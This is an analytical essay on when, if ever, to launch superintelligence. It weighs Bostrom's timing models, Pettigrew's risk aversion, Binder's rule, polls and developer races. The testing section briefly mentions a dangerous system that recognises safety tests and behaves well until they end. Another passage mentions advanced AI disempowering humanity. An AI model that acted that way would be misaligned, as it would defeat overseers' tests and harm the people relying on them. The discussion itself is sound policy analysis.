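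Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should act as if they did. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must choose, without consulting them, between turning back and attempting a dangerous stretch where a fall would injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that anyone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Under Buchak's stricter principle, anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should use the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people would refuse the risk. Still, most people are cautious, and he expects future generations to be cautious too, so an average of people's attitudes that favours the risk-averse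 might be cautious enough to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to donate to it. Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and he says he doesn't know what to conclude. He hopes to make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

### Whose caution should count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the argument from the climbers. They think a person's attitude to risk may be only a personal judgement about how to pursue goals, and that others have little reason to adopt it unless they act as that person's representative. The simpler principle that people shouldn't impose serious risks of harm on others without consent would also explain why the leader should turn back. This principle permits a doctor to perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to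 it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle might forbid the operation, since the patient could well be cautious.

Future people raise a further problem because present choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties. The child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. If she waits until her settled thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to have a merely satisfied life and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the cautious child's attitude favours the certain outcome and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

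Policy on AI could shape attitudes in a similar way. People might become cautious after a century under a ban, or bold after a successful launch, and in either case approve of what the government had done. Consulting them would then only ratify its choice. Pettigrew responds to this kind of problem by arguing that if every possible population would be cautious on the whole, the choice should be cautious too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that they all would be.

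Mogensen accepts that people's attitudes to risk may deserve respect, but he denies that this supports caution on behalf of future generations. His objection concerns whether to add up people's welfare before or after applying risk weighting. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to him, gives a simple case. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or the movement of a stock index can decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Suppose the odds are even and both use r(x) = x². The gamble is worth 0.5² × 5, or 1.25, to each, so both prefer the certain 2. But the gamble produces a total of 5 whatever the index does, while the safe option produces only 4. Anyone who adds up welfare first and then applies risk weighting will therefore choose the gamble, against the wishes of both people affected.

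Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes requires the other order, assessing each person's prospects by that person's own attitude and then combining the results. That works for Asa and Bea, who exist either way. But almost everyone in Pettigrew's long futures exists only in some outcomes, and the method fails for such people because nobody can assess the prospects of a person who is missing from the other outcomes.

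Pettigrew replies that a total utilitarian doesn't have to justify the choice itself to each individual. Utilitarianism settles what is valuable but not which probabilities or attitude to risk to use, and the decision-maker should be able to justify those to the people affected. Asa and Bea may complain that they both wanted the safe option, but each was thinking of her own welfare, while the decision-maker had to think of the total. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the climbing example persuasive, because the leader turns back when some of her companions would refuse the climb, while Pettigrew's rule can require a risk that everyone would refuse.

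### If caution is right anyway

A government might be cautious for its own reasons, whatever future people would want. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that it still shouldn't hasten extinction. If it fears a long, miserable future, it may do better to work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. However cautious the government is, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it raises the chance of a middling or happy future than if it raises the chance of extinction.

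They also doubt that the Quiet End Foundation could exist. Humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, so anyone trying to end it would need violent or destructive means, such as engineered weapons, runaway climate change or reckless AI development. Any of these could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off. Advanced AI, for example, might disempower humanity without making it extinct. Someone who fears a long, miserable future therefore has no good reason to welcome an uncontrolled path just because it may end in extinction.

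These replies do not challenge the decision rule itself, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a stranger consequence of it. They imagine that every civilisation has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100 and a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100, with all civilisations sharing the same fate. With r(x) = x², a planet's future is worth −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Humanity could die out now and let civilisation develop on one other planet, for a total of −2. Or it could wait for a technology, with a 50% chance of being feasible, that would let it prevent civilisation there before dying out. The new option should be welcome, since under the rule the other planet's future is not worth the risk. Yet the plan to wait is worth −15.5. Adding a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0 reduces the weight of utopia from 49% to about 12%, but reduces the weight of dystopia only from 51%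 to about 28%.

The same feature of the rule can make safety research look worthless. In the earlier example, the extra risk from AI was equally likely to be 5% or 40%, and tests that revealed the true figure added 7.5 points of expected value. With those tests, the government could launch if the risk is 5% and keep the limited future if it is 40%. With r(x) = x², this plan is worth about 80.6, barely more than the 80 from never testing. At the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable, the plan is worth about 78, so the government should refuse the tests even if they are free and instant. It would still launch if it already knew that the risk was 5%, but the plan exposes it to a 2.5% chance of extinction that it could avoid by not testing.

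Buchak argues that refusing free information is sometimes reasonable because the information might mislead. That is a serious worry about AI, where a test that wrongly cleared a dangerous system could be worse than no test. But this defence doesn't apply to the example here, because its tests are perfectly accurate. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that it doesn't apply to the two planets either, because waiting there brings a new ability and can't mislead anyone.

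## Deciding how long to wait

A pause that makes a later launch safer can be better than either launching now or never launching, as the first worked examples showed. How long the pause should last depends on how fast research reduces the risk and how much harm the delay does.

Waiting also lets a government see how the research turns out before it commits. In the running example, the limited future is worth 80 and launching today, at a 30% risk, is worth 70. Suppose that ten years of research are equally likely to cut the risk to 5% or to achieve nothing, and ignore any loss from the delay. A government that committed today to launching in ten years would get the average of 95 and 70, or 82.5. One that waited to decide would launch only if the research had worked and otherwise keep the limited future, for an average of 95 and 80, or 87.5. The extra 5 points are option value, which exists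 because a government can usually end a limit but nobody can undo a launch.

Someone who values the limited future at 10 gets no option value in this example, because she would launch in either case. She still gains from waiting (82.5 rather than 70), but only because the launch becomes safer on average.

People die while a government keeps its options open, so the gain in safety has to be set against those deaths.

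### Surgery now, later or never

Bostrom compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. He thinks the comparison critics often make, to Russian roulette, is misleading because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Her decision depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, as the decision about AI depends partly on whether safety research will soon reduce the risk.

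The comparison exaggerates the urgency. The patient has months to live, while the average person has decades, so humanity can wait much longer for a better surgeon. (She can also refuse the operation, which most of humanity can't.)

Bostrom's first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. It uses the figures given earlier, 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which give a threshold of 97%. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose, they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

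The 97% is easy to misread, partly because Bostrom's table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". In a reply to a reader, he warned that calling 97% acceptable would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under the given assumptions. It leaves out much that matters, including who gains and who loses. It also gives failure a value of zero, which excludes fates worse than death.

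Even if the model's assumptions hold, the threshold only compares launching today with never launching. At a 50% risk, launching today gives people 700 expected years, far more than the 40 they would get by never launching, but they might get far more still by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that "now or never" is a false choice therefore applies to this model, but not to Bostrom's later ones, which all include the option of waiting.

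### The best date for people now alive

The timing model still counts only the remaining years of people who exist today. It treats the launch as a single event, although Bostrom expects the real transition to be more gradual. If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the length of life afterwards. The wait that makes the total as large as possible is

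t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where

- t* is the best number of years to wait
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, here 1/40, or 2.5%
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400, or about 0.07%
- r is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A fall of 10% a year, from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%, gives an r of about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

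With p₀ at 50% and the risk falling by 10% a year, the bracket is 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105)/(0.025 − 0.0007), or about 2.68. Dividing its logarithm, 0.987, by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. The table compares this with other waits, using the formula for E(t).

| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living to the launch and surviving it | Expected remaining years |
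|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 57% | 813 |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 38% | 561 |
| For ever | None | None | 40 |

At first, waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk is 50%, another year of research lowers it by about 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the deaths offset only about 1.25 points of that gain. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, a year of research lowers it by only about 2 points and the deaths offset about as much, so there is nothing more to gain by waiting.

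The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The starting risk affects only how long that takes. This also makes the plan stable, because someone who repeats the calculation after five years will find that 4.4 years remain, as long as the death rate and the pace of research haven't changed.

A moderate error in the launch date does little harm. If the wait were 20 years instead of 9.4, people now alive would lose about a tenth of their expected years, but the risk at launch would fall by two thirds. Anyone who cares even modestly about later generations might accept that trade.

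The model also overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the real one, because Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of roughly eight billion people. The rate can be this low even though people have an average of 40 years left, because most people now alive will die in old age, decades from now. The best launch date depends on the death rate around that date, not on the average length of life. With a rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years and a risk at launch of about 6%. If the rate rose to 1.1% as today's population aged, the wait would be about 16 years and the risk about 9%. Both waits are finite, but much longer than 9.4 years.

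The best wait is short when research is either very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rates, the best wait is under four years if the risk halves every year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. From that starting risk, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about ten years.

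In Bostrom's model, waiting several decades is best only if the starting risk is very high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 35.5 years if the risk falls by 1% a year and 58 years if it falls by 0.1% a year. (The published table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, but the formula gives about 31.) Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore use the model to argue for a pause of decades, but they would be unlikely to accept launching at the end of the 35.5-year wait, when the risk would still be 69%.

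### What moves the date

The basic model values a year of life 1,300 years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a yearly discount rate, ρ (rho), like the one in Jones's model, which changes m₀ + r in the formula to m₀ + ρ + r. With ρ at 3%, the best wait in the example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because discounting reduces the value of the distant years of life that a successful launch could bring, while the risk of dying at the launch is just as near.

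Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years as about 18. The threshold for acceptable risk is then 1 − 18/33, or 44% with unrounded figures, less than half the 97% without discounting. If safety research made no progress, a government that discounted at this rate should never accept a 50% risk.

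Success might make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate stays at 3%, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Impatience then favours an early launch, because delay postpones the better life. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait in this example would still be about 3.6 years, because a better future also makes it more important that the launch succeeds.

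Extra years may be worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom allows for this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years to a power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling those years then multiplies their value by about 1.67 instead of 2, and the best wait rises to 8.4 years.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
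| Years lose 3% of their value annually | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

The caution in the last row is mild. A person with those preferences would accept any risk of immediate death below 40% to double their remaining years. Bostrom remarks that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip for the same reward, and many would surely refuse at a much lower risk than 40%. People more cautious than this should wait longer.

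### Studying the finished system

So far safety has improved at a steady rate, but it may improve fastest once the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope their methods carry over. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

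In one of his scenarios, such a system is available today. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% would drop to about 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best pause for that starting risk is 1.3 years, compared with 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years for one of 80%.

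Each of those pauses ends exactly when an assumed stage does. The advice to pause for 1.3 years therefore mostly restates the assumption that fast progress lasts for 1.3 years, and nobody has data on how long it would last. The more general point, that a month of research is worth more at some times than at others, holds even if the numbers change.

This implies that it can be better to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it. Suppose the system is five years away and research would reduce a 50% risk by 5% a year until then. Bostrom finds that someone who could make it arrive today should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% after five more years of preparation, but the launch would happen five years sooner. With a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer brings the launch forward, and the best launch date is 2.2 years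 after the system would have arrived by default.

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards advanced AI capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He offers this as a possible practical conclusion and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The advice depends on developers being able to pause between building the system and launching it. If a developer's lead over its rivals is only a few months, as Bostrom believes, it might cover the first and most productive stage of the pause but not the following year. In the model, the system can also cause a catastrophe only once someone launches it. Unreleased models have already been involved in some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, so a finished superintelligence could be dangerous while researchers were still studying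 it. If holding it for 1.3 years carried a 10% risk of disaster, that would offset a good part of the 24-point reduction in risk from the pause.

Researchers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk nearly always fails. But one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a pass barely helps researchers tell those two apart.

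Even such crude tests are useful, because the government can base its launch decision on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. With the same stages of progress as before, the government following the best policy launches after 1.4 years on average if the starting risk was 1%, and after 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the third stage, testing instead brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because the government no longer has to treat a safe system as potentially very dangerous.

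Bostrom points out that tests are worth little if decision-makers won't act on the results. Tests would also be worth less if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well until they were over. His model excludes this possibility, because in it a system's chance of failing a test always equals the true risk.

### If later generations count

Bostrom had planned to repeat the analysis from an impersonal point of view but left that for future work, which he says might never get done. Binder's simpler 2021 model gives a rough version of that impersonal analysis. Bostrom summarises it as weighing the danger of staying in a vulnerable state against the one-off danger of the transition to superintelligence.

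Let h be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and let p(t) be the risk of a launch after t years. Humanity reaches a good future only if it survives the wait and then the launch, which has a probability of

e^(−ht)(1 − p(t)).

The best time to launch is when this probability stops rising. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion h, and research raises the chance of a successful launch by some other proportion. Binder's rule is to wait until the two are equal. If the risk falls at a steady rate r, as before, they are equal when

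p = h/(h + r).

This resembles the threshold for people now alive, except that it omits the ordinary death rate, because a person's death doesn't end humanity. Only the much smaller risk of existential catastrophe remains.

If h is 0.1% a year and the other numbers stay the same, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9%. The risk takes about 38 years to fall that far from 50%. The chance of a good future is then about 95%, compared with 81% for a launch after 9.4 years and 50% for a launch today. The next table shows the results of both formulas for a starting risk of 50%, with Bostrom's death rates and an h of 0.1%.

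| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people now alive | Risk at launch | Best wait under Binder's rule | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 50% | None | 50% |
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.14% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

The two views differ most when progress is slow. If research reduces the risk by 1% a year, people who care only about those now alive should launch at once, while people who count every generation should wait until almost everyone now alive has died. If progress is very fast, their preferred launch dates are little more than a year apart.

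They agree again when there is no progress, but for a reason that many people won't accept. Binder's rule assigns no value to the time before the launch, however good it is. A constant background risk would eventually destroy any civilisation that never launched, so under this rule a gamble at any odds is better than waiting. Someone who values the limited future at 80 out of 100 could reasonably prefer thousands of good years before that destruction to an immediate 50% risk of extinction.

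The answer also depends on h, which nobody knows. If h were 1%, the best wait would fall from 38 years to about 17, and the risk at launch would rise to about 9%. For someone who thinks a permanently limited future is nearly worthless, a 1% yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent would have the same effect as a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

How much the two views conflict also depends on the death rate. At Bostrom's 2.5% a year, waiting 38 years would leave people now alive with about 560 expected years, fewer than the 700 they would get from launching today. If their death rate averaged 1.1% during the wait, which is closer to reality, they would get about 940. On average, they would then have no reason to prefer launching today to waiting 38 years, though launching after 16 years would be even better for them.

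### Does waiting make a launch safer?

All these waits depend on the assumption that research steadily reduces the risk, and nobody has measured the rate. Bostrom tries values from 0% to 99% a year to cover the full range.

The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Reed (2026) summarises a June interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. Irving thinks the AI companies' safety plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. He also thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If he is right, waiting 9.4 years would mean holding back superintelligence for more than six years after developers could build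 it.

The greater difficulty of overseeing stronger models suggests that time alone won't make a launch safer, though it doesn't prove that the risk is rising, because researchers may be improving other safeguards. If developers keep making their models stronger while researchers study how to control them, the risk could stay the same or grow even if the research goes well. A pause that also stops the training of stronger models would let researchers work on models that aren't getting harder to control. The evidence therefore favours that kind of pause over delaying only the release of stronger systems, and it counts against the "swift" half of Bostrom's advice.

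It doesn't automatically favour waiting, though. If research achieves nothing, waiting brings no safety, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. In the main example, waiting 9.4 years gains people now alive about 210 expected years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but loses them about 140 if it stays at 50%. Committing to the full wait is therefore better than launching at once only if the risk has at least a 40% chance of falling at that rate.

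The option to end the wait early makes that requirement much easier to meet. Suppose the government can tell after two years whether the research is working, and launches then if it isn't. If the research fails, people lose only about 32 expected years, so starting the wait is worthwhile if the chance of progress is above roughly 13%. Under Binder's rule, with h at 0.1%, even a commitment to the full 38 years is worthwhile if the chance is above about 4%. Weak evidence that research will succeed can therefore justify starting a pause, even when it would not justify committing to a long one.

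A government that preferred the limited future to a 50% gamble would have even less to fear from starting, because it could leave the limit in place if the research failed.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Much of the pressure to launch early comes from disease and ageing, so medicine could reduce it. The medical research and brain preservation that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would lower m₀ in Bostrom's formula. The best wait would then be longer and the eventual launch safer.

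Suppose ordinary research doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. If people could expect 200 more years, the best wait would be about 24 years and the risk about 4%. Nobody has yet revived a preserved brain, but if brain preservation worked, it would have a similar effect, because people who could be revived after the launch would lose much less by dying before it. If half of those who died could be revived, the best wait would again be about 15 years.

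Bostrom imagines that, before the treatments exist, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive, and the whole wait would carry no more risk of death than ten years at present rates.

He doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would bring such a change quickly, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If death rates change suddenly at that stage, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for instance because of new bioweapons or a major war. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%, a doubled death rate would cut the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

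If death rates instead fell as low as superintelligence could make them, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. Nobody would then need the launch to live longer, but Bostrom finds that people might still choose it for a better life.

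## Whose interests count and who may decide

The best waiting times in Bostrom's models are averages over everyone now alive, and few people are close to the average. An 85-year-old with heart failure is unlikely to live to see a launch in twenty years, while a healthy student can expect to. Bostrom accepts that people's interests therefore conflict. If each person considers only their own prospects, he expects the old, sick, poor and miserable to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

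### Who gains from an early launch

The table applies Bostrom's timing formula to people with different life expectancies. The starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Only the 40-year row uses his own figures, and the rest are illustrations.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
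| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

If the launch took place on the date that suits people with 60 years left, the expected years of those with 10 years left would fall by half, from 701 to 348. If it took place on the date that suits people with 10 years left, those with 60 would lose more than a quarter of their expected years.

Poverty matters because poor people have less to lose and more room for improvement. In the earlier case where success lengthens the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff is 33% for someone whose life would be no better afterwards and 67% for someone whose life would become twice as good. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

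Many theories of social policy give more weight to a benefit when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best wait before launch, because the worse off are mostly the people who would gain from launching sooner. Suppose half the population has 10 years left to live and half has 60. If everyone's years count equally, the best wait is about 4.2 years. If the short-lived group's years count three times as much, the best wait falls to 1.7 years, and the risk at launch rises from 32% to 42% for everyone, including the long-lived group.

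This depends on treating people with little time left as worse off. One possible objection is that a 90-year-old has already had far more life than a child. Bostrom tests that idea by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger has the stronger claim just because she has lived less.

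Bostrom's "full cup" view is a more serious challenge. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but years beyond that add little because the cup is already full. Consider a 30-year-old who is certain to reach 70 without superintelligence. A successful launch can't add any years that count, so if it doesn't improve her life either, she should accept no risk. If it makes her life twice as good, the highest risk she should accept is 50%, far below the 97% of Bostrom's first model. The young also get priority on this view because they might not reach seventy, so the best time to wait before launch becomes much longer.

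Bostrom thinks the full-cup view mistakes the miseries of old age for a limit on the value of life. He sees no reason why the years after seventy should stop mattering if superintelligence restored people's health and kept their friends alive. He cites research by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but much weaker evidence about the value of a person's ninth century, since nobody has experienced one.

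Averages can also hide a conflict over who would benefit from success. In Bostrom's calculations, everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten got it and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average after success would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the cutoff would still be 77%. Nine people in ten would then face up to a 77% risk of immediate death and gain nothing from it.

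### The dispute over people now alive

Bostrom's calculation would leave out everyone not yet born, even if everyone alive shared in success. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier papers helped found longtermism. Bostrom plans to leave the impersonal analysis for later, but Häggström doesn't accept this as an excuse. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they publish first, especially when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second paper.

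Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers online. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixed view and so is worth working out separately. He added that his earlier, impersonal papers were even further from how governments decide, since voters care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners alive today.

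One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived out happy lives. On a strict person-affecting view, little is wrong with that outcome. The critic is right that hardly anyone holds the strict view, but this doesn't show how much weight future people should get. A defender of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people put the living first.

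The models count years and quality of life, but people also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for the sake of their elders. That seems reasonable for living relatives. But no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue, so including it can only lengthen the wait.

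Another reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 without superintelligence. Bostrom's first model therefore favours this launch, which nearly everyone would consider monstrous. The reader also argued that a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because in the second case the survivors could have descendants.

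Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. He also noted that such killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians reject even when everyone had the same chance at the start. These are good reasons to judge the two cases differently, and because the model can't distinguish between them, they are also reasons to doubt it as a guide to policy.

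Bostrom's defenders think his critics give too little weight to people alive now. One argued that if there could be more than 10^23 future people, giving each of them much weight makes the interests of the billions now alive negligible, and that no acceptable morality does this. He also argued that delay does grave harm. In his view, a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient who dies as a result, and a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients in the same way.

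An opponent answered that in that case the disease, not the regulator, kills the patient. People can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer but not an agency that refused to fund a cure. The surgeon example is stronger than this reply implies, since a ban does use force against people who want to help. But a launch that goes wrong kills people outright, so anyone who thinks harming is worse than failing to help has more reason to worry about launching than about delay. The defender of speed admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

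### What polls can say about consent

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient presumably has the final say. One reader objected that his models give that say to a social planner instead. Bostrom replied that one can analyse how a choice would affect people without settling who should make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor as legitimate as they could be, and he wanted to help people judge which decision to push for.

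Häggström considers it elitist that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that few would name a figure as high as 1%. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

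That is a much weaker requirement than consent in medicine, where a majority vote by the ward doesn't permit a surgeon to operate on a patient who hasn't agreed. It is closer to the way democracies authorise wars or nuclear power stations. A ban also needs some authority, because people who would die waiting have not consented to that either. The main reason to require more for a launch than for a ban is that voters who regret a ban can usually repeal it, though that doesn't help anyone who dies before the repeal.

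Nobody has asked the world's population about this choice, but pollsters have asked Americans several related questions. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on interviews with 2,140 adults in September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). The wording of the answers seems to make little difference, since 63% still said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which let people say they weren't sure (16% did).

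Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents are concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent such harm, since people can already misuse existing systems.

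These results give a government good grounds for regulating AI and slowing it down, but they don't show support for a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about what AI will do for science. Concern also doesn't measure how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned, and could still favour a launch if the highest risk she would accept is 5%. To come closer to measuring consent, a poll would describe the possible benefits, the range of expert estimates and the dangers of waiting, and then ask people what risk they would accept.

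Concern can also vary with politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so those advances alone can't explain the difference.

Polls give even less guidance about who should decide. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Fox poll also found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Voters aged 65 and over were more inclined than those under 30 to favor rapid advances, which fits Bostrom's account of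 who gains from speed. But the question gave competition with China as the reason to hurry, so older voters may not have been thinking about longer life.

Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill people in Nigeria and Indonesia whom neither the developers nor the pollsters had consulted, and an American ban could delay medicines for those same people.

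### When one developer stops

A world government could bring about the limited but safe future by choosing it, while a single company or country may only be able to choose which risks the world takes.

Suppose a careful developer would launch with a 15% risk of catastrophe and its only rival with a 25% risk. If success is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and the limited future 90, the careful launch has an expected value of 85 and the rival's launch 75. Both developers should then stop, but if only the careful one does, the world ends up with the rival's launch. For the careful developer, stopping is better than launching only if the rival has more than a two-in-three chance of stopping too, since 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 75 = 85.

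That assumes the careful developer would launch first. If both developers are equally likely to launch first, staying in the race is worth 80, and stopping is better if the chance that the rival also stops is above one in three. If competition also makes both less careful, raising their risks to 21% and 31%, staying in is worth 74, and the careful developer should stop even if its rival certainly won't.

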